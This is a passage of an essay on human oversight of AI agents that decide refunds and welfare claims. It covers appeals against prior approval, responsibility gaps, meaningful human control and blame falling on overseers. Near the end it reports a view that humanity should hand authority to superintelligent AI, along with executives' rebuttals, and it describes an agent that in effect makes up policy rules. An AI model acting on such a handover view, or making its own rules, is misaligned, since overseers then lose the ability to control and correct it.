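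He also doubts that a human decision is more dignified. Welfare claimants may have to describe private failings to a stranger who is in a hurry or dislikes them, and might prefer software that doesn't judge them. He cites studies in which probation officers who overrode risk scores made the predictions less accurate overall. After the US Supreme Court gave judges more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines in 2005, differences between judges' sentences almost doubled in some places.

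This evidence is about predicting whether someone will commit another crime, a statistical task that software may well do better than people. It is less relevant to a case like Taylor's, where a person checks a fact and discovers that a record is wrong. Huq accepts that such errors happen, but would rather fix the system than review individual cases, so he proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". His argument therefore counts against individual appeals as well as prior approval. He concedes in a footnote that he has no full answer to someone who thinks the state's legitimacy depends on people's personal participation.

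*A Right to a Better Decision*, an essay in The Regulatory Review on Huq's article, suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may fade in time. Even if it does, the tenant would still have the same objection to losing her home during an appeal.

### A refused refund and a refused benefit

Suppose the refund agent refuses a customer $180 because the courier recorded the delivery 40 days ago. In fact the parcel sat in a depot, and the customer received it only 15 days ago. A clerk who had to approve the refusal would have seen the same courier record and agreed with the agent. If the customer can reply with a photograph of the depot's collection slip and have a person reconsider within a week, the retailer treats them better than if a clerk had approved the refusal without hearing from them.

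The customer was owed a hearing, and the clerk's approval would not have provided one. This is the best reason to think that a right to contest a decision can respect people at least as well as prior approval does. But few designers seem to have planned for appeals, judging by the public documents that Shi and DiFranzo examined.

Welfare offices also approve decisions in a hurry. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada to cut the time for rulings on unemployment benefits from three hours to five minutes. An AI tool reads the hearing transcript and the evidence and recommends a decision, which a human referee then reviews and signs. At an ordinary reading speed, a referee can read about 1,200 words in five minutes, far less than the transcript of an hour's hearing. Agreeing is also less work, because a referee who disagrees has to revise the document,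 and the state agency then investigates the discrepancy.

Waiting for an appeal can do more harm when an agent has refused a benefit than when it has refused a refund. Suppose an agent refuses a tenant $900 a month in housing benefit because it has confused her with someone else. If her appeal is thorough but takes 60 days, she misses two rent payments, and the $1,800 she eventually receives may come after she has been evicted.

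In American constitutional law, the hardship a person could suffer while waiting for a hearing already affects whether the government must hold it before acting. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before a state cut off welfare payments, because an eligible recipient might have nothing to live on in the meantime. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it allowed the government to stop disability benefits before holding a full hearing, partly because those benefits did not depend on financial need. Both cases concerned people who were already receiving benefits, so they are weaker precedents for new applicants.

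The welfare office could pay the tenant until someone decides her appeal. If 100 people appeal each month and 60 of them are ineligible, appeals that take ten days would cost the office about $18,000 a month in payments it may not recover. Appeals that take 60 days would cost $108,000, so the office would have a good reason to decide them quickly.

Alternatively, the agent could grant benefits on its own but send every proposed refusal to an official first. If it would refuse 1,500 of 10,000 applicants a month, spending 40 minutes on each refusal would take 1,000 hours, compared with almost 6,700 hours for all applicants. The applicants facing refusal would also need a chance to reply before the decision, or the official would be working from the agent's version of the facts.

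Neither arrangement removes Huq's worry that wealth, education and social class will predict who appeals better than the merits of the case do. If 30 of 100 wrongly refused applicants appeal and reviewers correct 80 per cent of those refusals, 24 people get their money and 76 do not. Clerks who caught 60 per cent of errors beforehand would have helped 60 people. An office that relies on appeals should therefore treat each successful one as evidence of a possible fault in the system, search its records for other people affected, and pay them without waiting for a complaint. Individual appeals would then lead to the repair of the system that Huq wants.

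Deciding that the tenant lied about her income also involves a moral judgement, unlike checking that income against a limit. Huq himself thinks machines are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical component, and for those where historical data are scarce or nobody can define a good outcome. He and the people he criticises could therefore agree that a person should decide whether to accuse the tenant of fraud, though they would still disagree about the income check.

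### The responsibility gap

If an agent makes a wrong decision alone, it may be unclear who is to blame. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, define a responsibility gap as a situation where it is inherently difficult to hold people responsible for an undesired event. The philosopher Andreas Matthias, who introduced the idea in 2004, argued that it is fair to hold people responsible for a machine only if they can control it and predict what it will do. A machine that learns may act in ways that neither its maker nor its user could have foreseen, and blaming either of them then seems unfair.

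Often the only difficulty is a lack of evidence. The wrong refund for the headphones could be the fault of the model's supplier, the developer who wrote the date lookup or the manager who set the limit, and it may be possible to tell which from a good log.

The problem Matthias raised would remain even if everyone knew exactly what had happened, but people can easily exaggerate how often it arises. A manager who accepts an error rate of one in 200 to save money on clerks cannot foresee which customers will lose money, but has decided that some will. The manager can answer for that decision, and for the lack of an appeals process. Matthias's argument is more persuasive when an agent does something of a kind that nobody had reason to expect. Even then, the law can require the retailer to compensate the customer without finding anyone at fault.

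### Meaningful human control

Abbink and colleagues trace the phrase "meaningful human control" to the debate on autonomous weapons, where the British organisation Article 36 promoted it from 2013. Its supporters started from the observation that some human involvement is worthless. A soldier who presses "fire" whenever a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, does not control the weapon in any useful sense. A clerk who approves refunds without reading them has the same problem, though much less is at stake.

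In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven published one of the leading accounts of the idea. They built on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility (Liu and Xu, 2025, *Human-controllable AI*). According to that theory, people are responsible for an action if it comes from a mechanism that is their own and that responds to reasons. For example, someone driving home by habit does not consciously decide on every turn of the wheel but would brake if a child ran into the road, so the driver is responsible for the whole journey.

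Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted this into two conditions for control over an autonomous system:

- Tracking. The system responds to the relevant human reasons, and to the facts that bear on them.
- Tracing. Its conduct can be traced to at least one person who understands what it can do and recognises their own responsibility for it.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. A system can meet both while acting alone, much as the driver does while steering by habit, and can fail both even when a person signs off on everything it does. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes meaningful human control as something people can have even when they are not operating the system. The paper also reviews "boxed autonomy", an approach to weapons in which a person confines the system to set bounds, much like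 the refund agent's action limits.

To check tracking, later reviewers need to know whether the agent would have decided differently if the relevant facts had been different, which a count of wrong decisions doesn't show. The retailer could rerun 200 old cases about headphones with only the cable's delivery date changed. If any decision changes, the agent is responding to something that should not matter, even if every original refund was correct.

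It also matters whose reasons the agent responds to. Calvert describes a scale for automated driving that runs from the driver's immediate intentions to the values of society. An agent that refuses as many refunds as it can might follow its manager's wishes closely while ignoring customers' legal rights. Reviewers who judge it only by the manager's instructions would conclude it was under control.

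In some cases, tracking may require prior approval. If people have good reason to want someone to review a case before a tenant loses her home, a system that stops her benefit without that review does not respond to that reason. Liu and Xu go further and would limit AI to assisting people in high-risk operations such as surgery. They acknowledge that meaningful human control has no universally accepted definition, so the two conditions cannot determine exactly which decisions need prior approval.

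To meet the tracing condition, the retailer must name a person responsible for the agent's limits, its policy and its review rate. That person must also understand the agent. The retailer could test this by showing them 20 unfamiliar requests and asking what the agent will do with each. A manager who correctly predicts only half of the agent's decisions is poorly placed to answer for them. The retailer would need to repeat the test when the supplier replaces the model or the manager leaves.

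Abbink and colleagues warn against overrating human control. They argue that relaxing it does not necessarily create a responsibility gap and can make a system safer, as when a self-driving car replaces a driver who might be drunk.

### Blame for the overseer

An organisation can also close the gap unfairly, by blaming whoever was nearest. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator with little real control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the companies behind it. The legal scholar Melanie Fink calls an overseer who similarly absorbs legal responsibility a "liability sponge".

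Prior approval makes it easy to blame an employee who had little chance to catch the error. For example, a clerk might have two minutes to review each refund and see only the AI agent's conclusion, but the log still records the clerk's approval. If the refunds lead to losses, the manager can point out that an employee approved every payment.

Sterz and colleagues offer a way to judge whether this blame is fair. They argue that three of their four conditions for effective oversight are together enough to make an overseer morally responsible: power over the outcome, sufficient knowledge and self-control. By their account, a well-meaning clerk who lacks any of the three is neither an effective overseer nor morally responsible. An organisation that blames its clerks therefore has to show that they had the time, information and authority to do better.

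After-the-fact supervision removes part of the problem. Clerks don't put their names to individual payments, and nobody can reasonably blame a reviewer for failing to stop a refund that went out three weeks earlier. The reviewer also has better evidence and more time than a clerk approving payments in real time.

But the blame may move to the reviewer, because faults look obvious in hindsight. Suppose a fault wrongly closes one customer's account a month, and the retailer discovers it only after 14 customers have lost money. If reviewers open 5 per cent of decisions and recognise 80 per cent of the errors in them, there is a 56 per cent chance that they will miss all 14. They could have done their job exactly as planned, so whoever set the review rate at 5 per cent should answer for the result.

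The retailer can reduce this danger by deciding in advance who answers for what, according to who has the power to prevent each failure:

| What went wrong | Who should answer first |
|---|---|
| The payment software let the agent exceed its limit | Whoever built and tested the limit |
| Nobody opened the faulty cases | Whoever set the review rate |
| A reviewer with enough time and evidence passed a clear error | The reviewer |
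| A reviewer reported the fault, but the agent kept running | Whoever could have halted it |
| Customers had no practical way to appeal | The manager who put the agent into service without one |

Such a list can be abused too. A retailer could write that its reviewers are "accountable for all decisions of the agent" but give them no power to halt it. An outside assessor should compare each person's duties with their powers. The reviewers also need protection when they report problems, or they will have a reason not to find any.

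### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, AI companies quarrelled publicly over who should decide. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. Supporters of this view, she writes, argue that once AI is demonstrably better than people at preventing deaths, keeping people in charge becomes irrational or even unethical. She cited a February interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of turning safety-critical cases over to AI, though he has also said that people will want to stay in charge of many things even if they make worse decisions.

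Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI had spoken publicly against a handover. Anthropic replied that Amodei has often advocated human control and that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

The same day, Amodei rejected the view attributed to him. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as saying that neither efficiency nor security can justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He opposes letting AI govern society but favours many uses of AI to complete a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He would slow or stop some of these uses, for instance where AI develops more powerful AI without adequate human supervision. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human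 control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reports that Axios stood by its report, and thinks the executives may disagree less in practice than their language suggests.

Amodei's distinction fits the refund agent well, because people write the policy and the agent applies it. His argument about legitimacy also resembles the case for a right to a human decision, because neither depends on how accurate the machine is.

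A welfare agent's work is harder to classify. Deciding one claim is a task, but an agent that decides 10,000 claims exercises the power of the state over people who cannot go elsewhere. Suppose the rules excuse a claimant who misses an appointment for "good reason", and nobody has defined the phrase. The agent has to decide whether a sick child or a cancelled bus counts, and if it treats every claimant the same way, its answer becomes the policy. To keep the agent to a task, reviewers would then have to look for rules it has in effect made up and send them to officials who have the authority to make them.
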